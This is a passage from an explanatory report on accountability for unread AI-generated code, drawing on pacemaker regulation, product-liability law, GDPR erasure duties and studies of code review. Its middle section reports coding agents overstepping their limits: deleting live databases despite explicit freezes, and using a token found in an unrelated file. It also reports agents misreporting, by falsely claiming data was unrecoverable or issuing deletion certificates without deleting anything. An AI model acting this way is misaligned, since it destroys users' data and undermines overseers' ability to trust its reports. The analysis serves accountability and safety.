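Suppose the manufacturer discovers the clock fault after the pacemaker is on sale, and an agent corrects it in a minute. The correction changes the design of an approved device in a way that affects safety, so the manufacturer normally needs FDA approval of a supplement to the original application. A major design change goes through a 180-day supplement and a minor one through a quicker "real-time" review. A shorter 30-day notice is available for manufacturing changes but not design changes.

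Manufacturers use supplements often. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices that received premarket approval between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the FDA had approved 10,776 supplements for these devices, about two-thirds of which concerned manufacturing. Of the 1,635 design changes, 61% went through the real-time review. Only 132 of all the supplements, or 1.2%, were of the type that requires new clinical data.

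Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The study cannot show that the changes caused the recalls, because a heavily used device might have more of both. The association is still a reason for caution about a tool that makes changes so easy.

A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. Changes that follow the plan then need no supplement, provided that the device remains safe and effective. The plan has to describe the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, so a plan that lets an agent improve the pulse routine without specifying the changes would be very unlikely to qualify.

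The strongest evidence that software changes are dangerous comes from an old FDA analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. The FDA attributed 242 of the recalls (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the fault when it changed the software after the product's initial release. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers analyse the effect of even a small change on the whole program and retest the parts it could have affected.

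Newer figures show how often software causes recalls, but not how often later changes to the software are responsible. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that software caused 3,715 of 43,100 recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, or about 9%. Only 283 of these carried a label that mentioned a software change. Most of the others were labelled "software design", which could describe a fault in the first version or in a later one, so the low count does not mean that changes have become much safer.

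Among the devices with premarket approval that Dubin and colleagues studied, software design accounted for 11% of recalls. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 safety notices from 20 countries. Fifty of these updated earlier warnings, and when the researchers traced them to the original problems, software accounted for 31%, the same share as electrical faults. A few notices reported that a device failed to sense the heart or ran part of its program late, either of which could break the pulse requirement.

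An approved correction still has to reach patients. In 2017 Abbott released a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and their pacemakers ran in backup mode for about three minutes during the installation. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that a device would stop working altogether, or about 14 failures if every patient accepted the update. Doctors had to weigh this against the risk of an attack on the device. A manufacturer that issues frequent corrections repeats the risk of device failure each time.

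### The European route

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts pacemakers in the highest risk class. The manufacturer applies for approval to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess devices. The notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documents, including the evidence that the software works. It must also approve later changes that could affect safety.

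The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the "state of the art". It does not mention AI-generated code or require anyone to read the program. In practice, manufacturers use IEC 62304 to show that they meet the requirement. The current version of the standard dates from 2015. The EU has not formally adopted that version under the regulation, but the Johner Institute considers it the state of the art.

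Two other duties concern who answers for the device. Each manufacturer must have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, who makes sure that someone checks the devices properly and keeps the technical documents up to date. The company may not penalise that person for doing the job, which gives them some of the protection that a reviewer in a moral crumple zone lacks. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. This makes it more likely that a small firm can compensate the victims of a faulty pacemaker.

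The committee revising IEC 62304 received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and decided to write a second one. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected the final draft of the new edition in 2028 at the earliest and publication perhaps in 2029. The 2025 draft replaced the three safety classes with two levels and combined classes B and C in the higher one, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Some German experts have discussed letting manufacturers keep the distinction between B and C in their own plans. A pulse routine would be at the higher level either way.

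The draft also includes an annex on AI, but IntuitionLabs reports that the annex contains only guidance and covers health software that contains AI. The next edition will therefore have no specific rules for fixed code that an AI agent wrote, unless the committee adds some.

### *Riegel v. Medtronic*

If the clock fault kills a patient in Europe, the family can bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the manufacturer cannot defend itself with its certificate alone. In the United States, FDA approval may block a similar claim.

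In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation. He and his wife sued under New York law, arguing among other things that the design was defective. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The court held that premarket approval, which the catheter had, sets federal requirements for each device, and that a jury that found the approved design unsafe would be adding a state requirement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had never meant to take away injured patients' right to compensation.

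The ruling does not protect the makers of most devices cleared through the 510(k) route. In 1996 the court had allowed a Florida woman, Lora Lohr, to sue Medtronic over a pacemaker wire cleared that way. The makers of the riskiest devices therefore have the most protection from lawsuits, on the theory that the FDA has already examined those devices closely.

That theory is weaker for unread code. If the FDA approved the pacemaker without seeing the pulse routine, and nobody at the manufacturer had read it either, the patient could lose the right to sue over a fault that no one ever had a chance to notice. The patient could try suing the coding agent's maker, but a court might reject that claim too, because it would also require a different design from the one the FDA approved.

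Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law recognises a matching duty. They might have a claim if the pacemaker's code differed from the approved design, or if the manufacturer recorded a unit check that nobody carried out. But the patient has to identify the violation, often before seeing the company's internal records. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether breaking a general quality rule is enough to support a claim.

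Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires, for example, reached the market through a supplement to an older approval. Medtronic withdrew them in 2007 because they could fracture. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of patients' claims, relying on *Riegel*. Medtronic still agreed that year to pay $268 million to settle lawsuits over the wires.

Strict liability is supposed to put financial pressure on manufacturers to check their code, but *Riegel* removes much of that pressure for approved devices. The manufacturer still faces serious threats, although none of them compensates the patient. The FDA can order a recall, withdraw its approval or ask a court to stop sales, and doctors may switch to a competitor.

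Managers can face criminal charges as well. The federal law that governs medical devices also covers food, and in 1975, in a case about rats in a food warehouse, the Supreme Court confirmed that executives can be guilty of a minor offence under that law even if they did not know about the violation. Prosecutors need to show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it. In 2011 four executives of the device company Synthes received prison sentences under this doctrine over unauthorised trials of a bone cement. Never having read the code would not be a defence for an executive in charge of pacemaker software, although prosecutors would first have to prove that the company had broken the law.

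## What data protection rules require of code that deletes data

Unlike a new pacemaker, a new deletion routine needs no approval before a firm starts using it. Data protection authorities usually look at the routine only after a complaint, an inspection or a leak, and then expect the firm to prove that the routine works. The main European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and requires firms to erase personal data they no longer need and to protect the data they still need from accidental loss. A deletion routine can therefore break the law by deleting too little or too much, and a change that prevents one mistake can cause the other.

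### Following one request through a system

Suppose Maria, a customer of the photo company, asks it to erase everything it holds about her. Her name and email address are in the main database, and her photographs are in a separate file store. She once ordered a printed album. An AI agent wrote the company's deletion routine, and nobody has read it.

The company no longer needs the photographs, but tax law requires it to keep the invoice for the album for several years. The routine must therefore delete Maria's account but keep the invoice. A developer can set up a database so that deleting a customer also deletes every record linked to that customer, which programmers call a cascade. This conveniently removes her photo captions, but it could delete the invoice too. Without the cascade, the database may block the deletion of a customer who still has an invoice, and an agent might respond by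 skipping such customers.

Many programs start with a "soft" deletion. The routine marks Maria's record as deleted and the website stops showing it, but the data stays in place. This gives the company perhaps 30 days to undo a mistake before a second routine should remove the data for good. If the agent never wrote the second routine, or it stops running, the data remains but the website looks the same.

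Even a permanent deletion removes data only from the places the routine covers. Small versions of Maria's photographs may remain in a cache, a temporary store that makes pages load faster. Her email address may be in log files and old support messages, and the firm that printed the album has her name and address. The GDPR normally requires the company to tell the printer about the erasure.

Last night's backup also contains Maria's data. Editing a backup could damage the copy the company needs after a disaster, so many firms wait for old backups to expire, for example after 90 days. If the main database fails on day 40 and the company restores a backup from before Maria's request, her account comes back. To prevent this, the company can keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the backups and delete those customers' data again before a restored system goes live.

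Another solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key. When Maria leaves, the company destroys her key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including those in the backups. The invoice needs a different key, because the company must still be able to read it. This method doesn't affect unencrypted copies, such as the pictures in the cache, and it fails if a backup also contains the key. It also works only if nobody breaks the encryption while the copies exist.

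### Why a passing test does not prove erasure

An obvious test creates a fake customer, runs the deletion routine and searches for the customer on the website. The test passes if the record no longer appears. But it would also pass if the routine had only soft-deleted the record, left copies in the logs and backups, or wiped the whole database.

In a better test, the tester gives the invented customer a name that appears nowhere else, orders an album in that name and waits for the nightly backup before asking for erasure. The tester then searches the databases, file store, cache and logs directly for the name, and restores the backup on a separate machine to see whether the customer's data reappears. The tester also checks that the invoice and other customers' photographs are still there.

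This would catch most of the faults in Maria's case, but a tester can search only the places they know about. Someone who understands the program might remember that it writes email addresses to a log whenever a payment fails, and an AI model could find this by reading the code. Neither would find a spreadsheet of customers that an employee exported last year, so the company also needs to know what its staff do with the data.

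### The GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance

The GDPR places these duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A person can demand erasure on six grounds, for example because the controller no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The controller can refuse on five grounds, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data and the need to defend a legal claim. It must erase the data "without undue delay" and report back within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

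Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles, one of which is to keep personal data no longer than necessary. If a regulator asks whether Maria's photographs are gone, the photo company has to produce evidence. The article does not require anyone to read or understand the code, but saying that an agent wrote it and the tests passed would be weak evidence if the tests checked only the website. Violations of people's erasure rights can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

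### The regulators' joint review

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national regulators coordinate their work, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The report identifies seven recurring problems. Four concern how staff handle requests: missing procedures, poor training, unclear information for the public and careless use of the legal exceptions. The other three relate more directly to code: difficulty setting retention periods, deleting data from backups and making data truly anonymous.

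Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for new backups to overwrite old ones. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always wise, but says organisations that leave one unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore from it. It has not yet explained what "without undue delay" means for a backup, so a firm that keeps backups for a year cannot be sure it complies.

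Some organisations thought that letting people delete an account or an app satisfied an erasure request, even though the data stayed in their internal systems. Others hid part of a record and treated the rest as anonymous. A coding agent told only to "let users delete their accounts" could easily make either mistake.

Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", which may be generous. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received only 764 responses, and in most countries the organisations were describing their own practices. Most had not received an erasure request in the previous two years, so many of the procedures they described had hardly been used.

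### Danske Bank

The best-known case about proving deletion involves Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In 2020 the bank told the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, that it had kept some personal data longer than necessary. Datatilsynet opened an investigation that November. According to the EDPB's *Danish SA*, the bank had more than 400 systems for which it could not document whether it had set rules for storing and deleting data or whether anyone had deleted data by hand. These systems held data about millions of people.

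In April 2022 Datatilsynet reported Danske Bank to the police and proposed a fine of 10 million kroner (about €1.3 million). It based the case on Article 5(2), so it did not have to show that the bank had harmed any particular customer. The bank said its customers' data had been secure all along. Its chief technology officer, Bo Svejstrup, called the task "very complex" and said introducing deletion deadlines in some systems had taken a long time.

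In Denmark, Datatilsynet can normally only recommend a fine, which a court then decides, although CPO Magazine reported that the regulator had fined the bank. No court ruling or agreed payment in the case appears to have become public since. The proposed fine is less than 25,000 kroner for each undocumented system, probably less than the cost of working out what one such system does with its data.

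These systems predate coding agents, so a firm can lose track of its deletion rules without using AI. Agents might help a bank fix this by reading 400 old systems and listing where each stores personal data, but someone would still have to decide how long the bank may keep the data.

### Two Danish cases that reached judgment

Danish courts have imposed fines in similar cases. In 2023 the Eastern High Court fined the hotel chain Arp-Hansen 1 million kroner over about 500,000 customer profiles, according to the IAPP's *Denmark's High Court fines hotel chain over data storage* (2023). The chain had set clear deadlines of its own, but its systems did not follow them. The judgment published by Danmarks Domstole, the Danish courts, gives the deadlines as 380 days for complete profiles and 180 days for incomplete ones.

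The furniture company ILVA had set no deadlines for deleting data from an old system that covered about 350,000 customers. Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025) reports that the High Court raised ILVA's fine to that amount in September 2025. The court also considered that ILVA's managers knew there was no deletion process, which made the violation closer to an intentional one, according to VinciWorks' *Legacy IT meets GDPR*. By the same reasoning, managers who know that nobody understands their deletion code, but keep using it without checking it, may be in a worse position than managers who made an honest mistake.

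Other fines have been much smaller. The EDPB's examples include €70,000 for a Finnish parking company that kept data too long, among other violations, and €6,000 for a Dutch firm that ignored removal requests.

### California's deletion platform

California applies a stricter timetable to data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, the state's Delete Act of 2023 has let residents use a single website to ask every registered broker to delete their data. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and then delete the data within another 45 days.

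The platform sends brokers hashes, which are codes calculated from details such as an email address, rather than a plain list of names. The same text always produces the same hash, so a broker can hash its own records and look for matches. But a tiny difference in the text produces a completely different hash. If the broker's code fails to convert "Maria@Example.com" to lower case before hashing it, the code will find no match, delete nothing and finish without an error.

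A broker that misses a deadline faces a fine of $200 per request for each day of delay. If a faulty routine failed to delete 10,000 people's data for 30 days, the fine could reach $60 million. Because brokers may buy the same person's data again, they must repeat the deletion at least every 45 days, which requires keeping just enough information to recognise people whose data they have deleted. From 2028, brokers must also be independently audited every three years.

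### Erasing a storage device

Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until the computer reuses the space. The usual reference for disks that a firm plans to sell, reuse or throw away is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST issued the second revision in September 2025. US federal agencies follow the guidelines, and many private firms use them voluntarily.

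NIST describes three levels of erasure. "Clearing" a device means overwriting or resetting it so that ordinary software cannot recover the data. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and "destroying" it makes the device unusable, for example by shredding it. Overwriting a single file is unreliable on solid-state drives, which spread new data across their chips and may leave the old version in place.

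Destroying an encryption key can count as purging if the device encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it and no copy of the key survives. However, the guidelines cover whole devices, so they would help the photo company retire a disk but would not tell it how to delete one customer's data from a database still in use.

### What to record when nobody can explain the code

NIST also suggests completing a certificate for each device, stating what the firm erased, how, with which tool, when, and who was responsible. A firm with unread deletion code needs something similar for each erasure request, and some further records about the code itself:

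- a map of every place that holds personal data, including backups and suppliers, with the retention period for each and the reason for it
- a specification, approved by a named person, of what the routine must delete and what it must keep
- the exact version of the code that handled each request, and the test results for that version
- the date of each request, the decision, any data kept under an exception, and the result in each system
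- the results of regular searches for erased customers, including in restored backups

The last item matters most if nobody has read the code. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure, and it praises software that automatically generates proof of deletion. But if the deletion routine generates its own proof, the entry "deleted" shows only that the program reached the line that writes it. A routine that cheated as StrongDM's agents did could issue a certificate for every deletion without deleting anything. A separate program with its own access to the data should therefore run the searches. The records should identify Maria by a customer number and leave out her name and email address, or they would become another copy of her data to erase.

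With these records, the photo company could answer most of a regulator's questions without understanding the code. It would have more trouble if a search found Maria's photographs a year later. The regulator would then want to know how many other customers the fault had affected, and somebody would have to work out how the routine had missed her photographs.

### Deleting too much

Wrongful deletion can also happen without an AI agent. In May 2024 an Australian fund managing $124 billion lost its systems when Google Cloud deleted its account by mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) explains that the fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion reached all of them. The fund recovered because it had a backup with another company. A backup that the faulty program cannot reach gives the best protection against wrongful deletion,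 but an erasure routine is also most likely to miss that copy.

The deletions by coding agents that have attracted the most attention did not involve faulty deletion routines. In each case the agent itself ran a command on a live system while it was supposed to be developing software. (Amazon's Kiro reportedly did something similar.)

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted a database containing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back.

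Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the company was at fault. According to Fortune (2025), he called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit soon announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses another.

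SaaStr accepted some of the blame because it had not realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database. That was an understandable mistake for a customer using a product meant for non-programmers. Lemkin told Fortune that the same thing would probably have happened again, but that he would no longer believe an agent that said the data was gone. The Stack was less sympathetic. It considered "production" too grand a word for a quickly built pet project, and noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

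### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token (a password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

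PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data. The most recent backup he could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says that the request carried a valid token, so the system executed it as it would have executed a request from any other program. Railway's website already delayed such deletions for 48 hours, but the older connection that the agent used did not. The company has since added the delay there. Tom's Hardware read this as an admission of some culpability.

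Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised safeguards had not stopped the agent, and Railway, which had not asked for confirmation and had stored the backups in the same volume as the data. He left the model's share of the blame, and therefore Anthropic's, for a later post. He also said that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS could have chosen a token limited to one project, but conceded that Railway had not made that option obvious. Both may be partly right, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single task, such as managing web addresses.

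### The agent's act and the access it had

In both cases, the agent did something nobody had asked for, and could do so because it had access to live data. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give the agent that access. According to Crane, nobody made that decision, because the agent found the token in a file it could read. A firm therefore has to check what an agent can access, as well as what the firm meant to give it.

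If Replit had separated its databases, or if PocketOS's token had worked only on web addresses, the same mistakes would have done little or no damage. Crane's project rules and Lemkin's warnings in capitals were instructions that the agents could ignore. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be built into tokens and hosting systems. This puts much of the responsibility on the people who design and grant access. The makers of the agents are still responsible too, because they sell them for work on real projects and advertise their safeguards.

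Asking an agent what went wrong is of limited use. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Live Science warns against mistaking this for understanding. The message may be accurate, but the Replit agent's statement that the data was beyond recovery also seemed accurate at the time, and it was wrong. A log of the agent's commands that the agent cannot edit is much better evidence.

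The problem persists with more capable models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test database. The backups saved only part of the data.

The same limits on access would make a deletion routine that nobody has read safer. The photo company could let the routine delete only the data of customers on an approved list and keep invoices where it cannot reach them. It could also delay each permanent deletion for a few days, as Railway does. A short delay gives staff time to notice a mistake and should still let the company answer Maria within the GDPR's one-month deadline, provided that a later check confirms the final deletion.

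## Whether people can still understand the code they approve

Limiting what a routine can delete reduces the damage from a mistake, but somebody still approves the routine. The four views differ on how much that approval should count, partly because they differ on the factual question of whether people can still understand AI-generated code by reading it. If people can, a firm can reasonably ask a named engineer to answer for the code. If they can't, the engineer is approving code without understanding it and may end up as a moral crumple zone. The firm would then have to rely on other evidence or pay for any harm.

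### How long the reading takes

jedi.be's *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms* asks who is accountable when agents write 44,000 lines of code that no human has looked at. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 147 hours to read them, or nearly four working weeks. Few developers have that much time for review. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including a large European bank, and found that they spent a median of about three hours a week on it. At that pace, the 44,000 lines would take 49 weeks.

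Three hundred lines an hour is also rather fast. When Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in 1976, his teams covered roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), he reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found that reviews worked well at 200 lines an hour or less. A 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and reading at most 400 lines at a time, but the study came from SmartBear, which sells code review software. At 150 lines an hour, the top of Fagan's range, the 44,000 lines would take 293 hours.

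Even at 300 lines an hour, each developer who produces Willison's 2,000 lines a day would need a nearly full-time reader.

### What people know about code an AI wrote for them

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one small Java program by hand, write another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in a finished version of each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants without warning to find them.

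| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

People who used the chatbot finished their programs about ten minutes sooner and still understood them fairly well. But each task required only one method (a single named block of code), and the test came soon afterwards. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot's code. Ten of the 33 participants interviewed said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially.

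The last row is the most relevant to code review, because reviewers usually haven't seen the code before. If an agent wrote it, the colleague who submitted it may not have read it either. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Oertel's participants missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code, even though the programs were tiny and the participants knew to look for faults.

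Agents may weaken understanding more than chatbots do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on twelve questions about their own code. When everyone later had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did little better than the others, even though they started from better code.

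Reviewing the agent's edits helped only partly. Students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. The groups had only seven and six members, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on an earlier skills test. Even that group scored below the chatbot group's average.

A developer can produce working code without being able to explain it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), one of ten developers produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain it. Another explained their code well, though it passed only 31. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Recalling a line is a weak test of understanding, but someone who remembers nothing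 of their code will struggle to answer questions about it.

### Anthropic's trial of learning a new library

A reviewer also needs general skills, which AI help may keep people from acquiring. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so had little commercial reason to want the result it published.

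In the trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

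Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. People who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who handed the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%. These averages are rough because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, and the higher scorers may have asked better questions because they were already better programmers.

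Other trials have found a similar divide. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying did better on a later test, and part of the gain lasted a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such trials and describes gains for people who had AI explain things and losses for people who asked it for solutions.

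AI help therefore doesn't have to damage understanding, but a hurried developer is likely to use it in a way that does. In Anthropic's trial, the people who delegated everything finished fastest. More capable models may make delegating more tempting. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into errors and fixed them, which a developer can't do if the agent gets everything right the first time.

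### How many faults reviewers catch

Nobody appears to have measured well how often professional reviewers catch serious faults in agents' changes to a real system. A controlled study of expert developers comes fairly close, although it tested AI as the reviewer's assistant. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers given an AI-generated review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and that they did not save time or feel more confident.

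AI models are getting better at reviewing code by themselves. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, which sells coding tools, collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source projects. They showed AI reviewers the change that had introduced each bug and counted the bug as caught if one of the reviewer's top five comments identified it. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. The original reviewers had missed all of these, so an AI reviewer could catch many bugs that human reviewers miss.

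The test measured how many known bugs the AI found but not how many false alarms it raised. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from industry, where more of the bugs took knowledge of the rest of the project to find. A bank's payment system is probably more like that private code than like a popular open-source library.

### How often nobody reviews a change

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI alone had reviewed most of the rest. A person took part in reviewing only 16%.

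In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human review was about equally common for both. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But the reviews differed in content. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check.

Human review of agents' code may also have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the normal level for people's changes. However, for 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who had checked the code was the developer who had run the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts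 as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Some projects are stricter with AI agents than with people. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared, 12% of agents' pull requests without outside approval were merged, against 61% of people's.

None of these counts can show whether anyone read the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged changes by agents and found no visible feedback or correction in 79% of them. The reviewers may have read the code and found nothing to change, or they may not have read it. The figures also come from public projects, and banks and device manufacturers rarely publish such figures.

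### Automation complacency

People tend to watch a machine less closely when it is nearly always right, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. Rare faults are also harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Reading code differs from searching an image, but suppose reviewers missed faults at similar rates. If an agent put a fault in 50 of every 100 changes, reviewers would miss an average of 3.5 faults. If a better agent put a fault in only one of every 100, they would miss an average of 0.3. The firm would be safer overall, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of the faults the agent still made.

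In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for complacency in 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes did not rise over the same months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the reviewers' growing experience still predicted approval after controlling for the date and the size of the change.

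Yu and colleagues think reviewers are commenting less out of habit rather than justified trust. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and better code would also need fewer comments. Agarwal found that more changes now get a human review, which suggests that oversight is increasing. Both trends could be real if projects are tightening their rules while individual reviewers become less careful.

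*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. In October, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) described research showing that AI programs can reinforce bad decisions. The Australian bank CommBank and MIT recommend "beneficial friction", which means slowing people down enough to think, according to *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026). No bank appears to have published how many faulty code changes its reviewers approved.

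### Recovering understanding on demand

Some defenders of unread code argue that nobody needs to understand it in advance, because an AI model can read and explain it when a question comes up. Models can also reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program whose source is missing.

Engineers can check reconstructed code by compiling it and comparing the result with the original program. A match shows that the reconstruction does the same thing as the original, but it doesn't explain why the bank's cut-off check comes before its fraud check. Naur thought programmers needed to know such reasons to change a program safely. If an AI agent chose the order and recorded no reason, there may be no explanation for engineers to recover.

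Explanations of what code does can also be wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and had AI review them. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% and was lowest for bugs that took specialist knowledge to spot. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the AI raised a different concern and declared the function correct. The experiment was very small, and an AI designed and ran it.

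Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code. They also rarely ran the program, and even the best one did so in fewer than 10% of its steps. If the payment routine has a comment that each payment goes out only once, an agent may repeat this to the engineer without testing it. Similarly, the Amazon engineer followed advice that an agent had taken from an outdated wiki.

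Asking for an explanation may not teach people much either. In Balepur's experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on the questions about their code, compared with 65% for those who had pasted in the task description.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI explanations come in time during a serious failure. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some developers who cannot understand a bug let AI diagnose and repair it, then rely on tests to check the repair. But six of Oertel's participants described getting stuck in a loop in which they pasted in an error message, received new code and got another error. The operator of a settlement system, with two hours to recover, would not have time for many rounds of this.

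However, an engineer can often test an explanation quickly. Suppose a model's explanation for duplicate payments is that the routine creates a new reference for every retry. The engineer can cut the connection in a test system and check whether the second attempt has a new reference. This might take ten minutes, even if the engineer has never seen the routine before.

After finding the cause, the engineer also has to decide how to restart safely. An AI model can help with this too, but someone who already knows the system is more likely to ask the right questions while there is still time. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by removing the code that worked.

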